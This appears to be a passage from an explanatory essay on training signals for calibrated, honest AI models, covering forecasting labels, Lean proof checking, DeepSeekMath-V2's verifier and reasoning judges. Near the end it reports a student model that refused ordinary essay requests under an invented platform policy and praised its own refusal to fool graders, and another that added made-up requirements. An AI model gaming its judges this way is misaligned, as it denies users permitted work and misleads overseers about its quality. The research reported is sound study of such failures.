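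Finally, the student may remember the event. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model reading a 2021 statement from the US central bank. If the model was also trained on commentary from 2022, it can recall that inflation rose and does not need to infer it from the statement. Qwen3 has no official cutoff date, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of their training questions may be about events before its actual cutoff. Rewarding the student for recalling an event teaches it to be confident in its memory, which is poor preparation for forecasting events that have not happened yet.

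### Luck, delay and the temptation of the market price

A single outcome is a noisy label. On 70% of the events in the earlier example, the forecaster who claims certainty scores better than the honest one. The honest forecaster scores better only on average, and it would take about 84 such events for its expected lead over the forecaster who copies the crowd's 90% to reach two standard errors.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of this noise on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One student model trained on the true answers. For another, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and set the label to 100 with that probability and to 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first student gave the true answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%, no better than a student rewarded only for correct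 formatting. Levy's models also learned to answer 50% to every question when trained on the outcomes of real events.

Levy therefore used Polymarket prices as the labels. After this training, Qwen2.5 1.5B's forecasts were closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But the test also used market prices, so it shows only that the student learned to reproduce the consensus. Copying the market would improve most of these forecasters, since the market beat every model in the Polymarket study, but this training doesn't reward a student for correcting the market when it is wrong. In October 2026 Levy added a note saying that his experiments had used GRPO with the faulty division, which weakens his case against using outcomes as labels. The larger studies without the division suggest that outcomes are usable labels if there are enough of them.

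Waiting for outcomes is also slow. Using past events avoids the wait, but each new base model's training data covers more of the past, so old questions lose their value. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on questions that are still open and gives the reward when they resolve. This rules out leaked answers but limits training to events that resolve soon.

The questions that resolve are also a narrow sample. Names of people and places make up about 65% of the answers in the OpenForecaster training data, and Chandak and colleagues removed numerical answers. Prediction markets concentrate on elections, sport and cryptocurrency prices. Other questions have no date on which the answer becomes known, such as whether a historical explanation is right or whether an assistant described its own work candidly.

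### What models still decide

Language models wrote the questions in most of these studies and often decided what had happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Gemini 2.5 Flash determined each outcome from later news. Turtel and colleagues argue that its mistakes only add noise, because it never sees the student's forecasts. This prevents it from favouring the student, but both models could still misread a question in the same way. If both interpret "ceasefire broken" too broadly, their errors will all be in the same direction.

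An example from Levy shows how this could happen. A prediction market was on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. A Perplexity model that summarised the news concluded that missile fire on the day of the agreement had resolved the question to yes. The market was trading at 0.6%, and Levy says the summary misstated what happened. His student relied on the summary and answered 100%. If a resolver had made the same mistake, the wrong answer would have become a label.

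For OpenForecaster, a small Qwen model checked whether each answer matched the recorded one. Its grades agreed with a Llama model's on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them accurate at least 95% of the time. Matching answers is easier than judging truth, since the grader only has to recognize, for example, that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person. *FutureWorld* describes another system, from UniPat AI, that uses a rubric to reward the forecasting process instead of the outcome. This reward is available sooner, but it again depends on a judge's opinion of what good reasoning looks like.

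### Honesty on questions that never resolve

Some of the calibration carries over to other subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA student on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. Its calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 for the student rewarded only for correct answers. The improvement is large, but an average gap of 21 points is still poor. The student also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

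Training on forecasting had a similar effect. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involves predictions. An earlier workshop version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA. A developer could replace an answer with "I do not know" when the model's stated confidence is low.

These tests all have answer keys. For unresolved questions about events up to 2028, Chandak and colleagues could check only whether the forecasts were consistent, for example whether the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but the detailed table in the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The trained model did worse than the original on the check involving opposites.

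A model can also be well calibrated and still believe myths. If it states 100 claims with 95% confidence and 95 are true, it is perfectly calibrated, even if the five false claims are all popular misconceptions, such as that Napoleon was short. Training on outcomes could lower the model's confidence in everything it learned from hearsay, but the model would need some way to recognise which beliefs those are. Neither study of calibration on other subjects tested misconceptions.

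The reward also depends only on the number, not on the accompanying explanation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another Qwen3 model trained to forecast. The model was still overconfident, and answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. A probe reading its activations had about half the calibration error of its stated confidence, so the activations contained better information about the model's reliability than its stated confidence did.

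They also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five points, and in 23% of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article, the model was more open about its influence, adopting the claim and citing the article on 81% of the questions. They did not run these tests on the model before its forecasting training, so the results do not show whether that training made its explanations more or less faithful.

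## Proof checkers, tests and judges calibrated against them

A forecast can take months to resolve, but a computer can check a formal proof or run a program immediately, and luck doesn't affect the result. Developers use these results as training labels in mathematics and programming. Some also use them to improve the judges that grade open-ended answers, which no program can check.

### What a checked proof establishes

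Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A label based on the kernel's verdict hardly depends on what any model believes. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of a false theorem, even if every mathematician and model believed the theorem.

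The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a reader still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the English one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This makes the formal statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

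That mistake would do little harm in training, because the student could never earn the reward. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. If a translation assumed a natural number below zero, any conclusion would follow, because no such number exists. A student that writes its own formal statements could find such shortcuts by chance, and reinforcement learning would then teach it to repeat them.

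Some systems leave the translation to the model. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes Axiom's AxiomProver, which translates an English problem into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. The checker does not verify the translation.

Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to the Xena blog, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions that determine what the formal theorem means. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since a wrong list would probably have made the theorem false.

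The Riemann hypothesis needed much less reading, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the new proof.

### The three papers OpenAI withdrew

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

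Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code, so the error never went through the checker. Trying to formalise the argument would probably have exposed the error, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

A single mistake caused all three withdrawals, so they give little evidence of how many errors remain in the other papers without code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for research mathematics. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

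Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the checker may not have verified its main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, and it promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalizations. But a developer who labeled a paper correct whenever its code passed would be labeling about 13% of these main theorems correct without the checker having verified them.

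Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that people had still not checked this systematically, though the author had no reason to expect failures.

Somebody also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code used up the memory on the author's computer. The author made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine that could compile it, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

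### What a passed test leaves open

Program tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the chosen inputs. Suppose a program has to recognise prime numbers and is tested on the numbers from 2 to 8. A program that accepts 2 and every odd number passes all seven tests but wrongly accepts 9.

A proof can cover every input. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean code that passed the library's tests, and then proved that code correct. "Correct" here means that the code meets its specification. If a specification required only that decompressing a compressed file return the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

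Tests can also supply labels for sincerity about work. If a student reports that all its tests passed, a developer can check the report against the log without a judge. The developer cannot use the log to check broader claims, such as that the code is easy to maintain or that the student considered every reasonable design.

### A critic retrained on checkable tasks

Most answers that people want from an assistant can't be checked with a proof or a test. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. The company tried to use checkable tasks to improve the grading of the rest.

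For checkable tasks, simple rules gave 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. DigitalOcean lists the subjects as mathematics, science, logic, complex instructions, faithfulness, coding and safety. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, K2 graded its own answers. A technical summary of *Kimi K2* gives the steps:

1. Moonshot trained K2 as a critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
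2. K2 wrote several answers to each open-ended prompt.
3. The critic compared the answers in pairs and ranked them by a set of rubrics, some of which people had written. It could decide how much weight to give them.
4. K2 also answered checkable prompts during training, and Moonshot used the results to keep updating the critic.

The fourth step provides the outside information. Suppose the critic prefers a confident but wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The answer key shows that the solution is wrong, and the update makes the critic less likely to prefer similar ones. If the critic had been rewarding a confident tone or skipped steps, the correction could also improve its rankings of essays and research reports. Using K2's latest answers also helps, because the critic then trains on the kinds of mistake K2 currently makes.

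The correction cannot supply facts missing from the checkable tasks, so the critic could still favour a biography that repeats the myth that Napoleon was short. The rubrics might not help, because the criteria DigitalOcean describes include clarity, fluency, objectivity and not opening with praise.

Moonshot reported test scores for the finished model, but those scores also reflect its training text and the rest of its reinforcement learning. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model whose critic stayed fixed, so no published result isolates how updating the critic affects truthfulness. A direct test would have the updated critic and the fixed one rank open-ended answers whose claims people had already checked, including some answers that contain popular misconceptions.

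### A verifier for proofs written in English

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language lie between the two kinds of task. Lean cannot check them directly, but experts can usually agree on whether they are valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade such proofs. They wanted to go beyond rewarding correct final answers, because faulty reasoning can produce the right number and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Models trained on final answers also often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

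The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The grading model, or verifier, had to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave s and the verifier s′, the reward for the score was

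1 − |s′ − s|

This reward had a loophole. If the expert gave a proof 0.5 because it missed a case, the verifier would earn full marks for also giving 0.5, even if it cited an error that did not exist.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's written criticisms on whether the faults were real and justified the score the verifier gave the proof. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The second model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But because the same model helped set the reward and measured the improvement, part of the gain may reflect criticisms that it rates highly without their being better.

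### Rewarding an accurate view of one's own proof

The verifier then supplied the rewards for a student that wrote proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, the student tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the student's own score, and m is the rating of the student's written assessment. An answer in the wrong format received no reward. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

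| Proof | Verifier's score | Student's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw earns the student 0.24 points more than denying it if the verifier detects the flaw, and 0.24 points less if the verifier misses it. OpenAI's confession judge can use the confession to find a fault, but this verifier scores the proof without the student's assessment. Even if the second check confirms that the student has described a real flaw, the reward stays at 0.76 because the student's score differs from the verifier's.

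### How the labels became automatic

As the student improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and expert scoring became slower. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier write several analyses of each proof to point the experts to possible faults. They then automated the labels:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model checks several times whether the fault is real, and a majority decides.
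3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts, or the researchers discard them.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no number.

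Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 5% chance of detecting a certain fault on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 64 attempts will find the fault about 96% of the time. If it never detects that kind of fault, all 64 attempts miss it, the flawed proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier trains on that label.

People still provided the original scores, rated the criticisms, made the spot checks and judged the final tests. In those tests, the model refined a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults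 in its own proofs.

These expert marks are much better evidence than the paper's comparison on 91 in-house problems, in which DeepSeek's own verifier rated the DeepSeek model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The marks show that a model can learn to grade proofs well enough to train a strong prover. Shao and colleagues did not test whether the student became more candid outside mathematics, and they did not publish results for a student trained without the 0.24 term.

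### Judges that reason before they score

Other developers hope that judges will grade open-ended answers better if they reason at length first, as models do in mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) by training student models against different judges. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the "gold-standard" judge, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to predict its scores.

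Some of these judges gave only a score. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning, with more reward the closer their score was to gpt-oss-120b's. A third group used only reinforcement learning. The table shows the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect, and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave their students at the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement | Students' final scores |
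|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.89 | High |

Nearly all the students eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. For students trained by score-only judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The judge with the highest agreement still produced poor students, so a developer could not have chosen a good judge by measuring agreement on a fixed set of answers.

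The 8B judge's agreement also rose with more reasoning, from 0.80 at about 43 tokens per answer to 0.89 at about 980. gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores on average to the students trained with the judge that reasoned longer.

The researchers then read the answers and found that the best-scoring student had learned to deceive both judges. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, this version of Llama 3.1 8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used the same strategy. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but it still deceived gpt-oss-120b.

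The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, a public test graded by GPT-4.1, the student scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama student, trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard questions, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had learned to add requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request.

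The small reasoning judges probably learned the weaknesses of gpt-oss-120b along with its reasoning, so a student that learned to exploit the small judges could also exploit gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues did not measure truthfulness separately, but the winning answers contained an invented policy and false praise. The students trained from Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard, so the scale of the deception may depend on the student.

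In this experiment, a program calculated the judges' training rewards, but only by comparing their scores with another model's opinion. K2's critic trained partly on results that did not depend on a model's opinion, but nobody has published a similar test of whether these tricks work on such a critic.

### Testing the judge before training the student

Other work from 2026 extends the approach but does not establish how far it generalizes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which trains a judge to write principles for each task and rewards its verdicts by fixed rules, and Writing-Zero, which adapts the procedure to creative writing. The survey attributes the benefit in the medical model Baichuan-M2 to medical evidence and criteria, and says that records, conversations and human standards still determine what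 the grader learns to reward. That fits the results on labeling truth from easy questions, where labels for simple comparisons did not reliably carry over to political claims.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that training a model on its own criticism is more reliable with safeguards, such as filtering out poor criticisms, using different models as critics or adding external validation where it exists.

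While K2 relies on continual updates, *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward for open-ended tasks against counterexamples before any use and repairs it when it fails. Each repaired reward must also pass the earlier cases. The reward then stays fixed while in use, so it cannot drift along with the answers it grades.

The protection depends on the counterexamples. Good ones would include an invented policy like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment and a fluent biography that calls Napoleon short. But someone who knows the biography is wrong has to add it.
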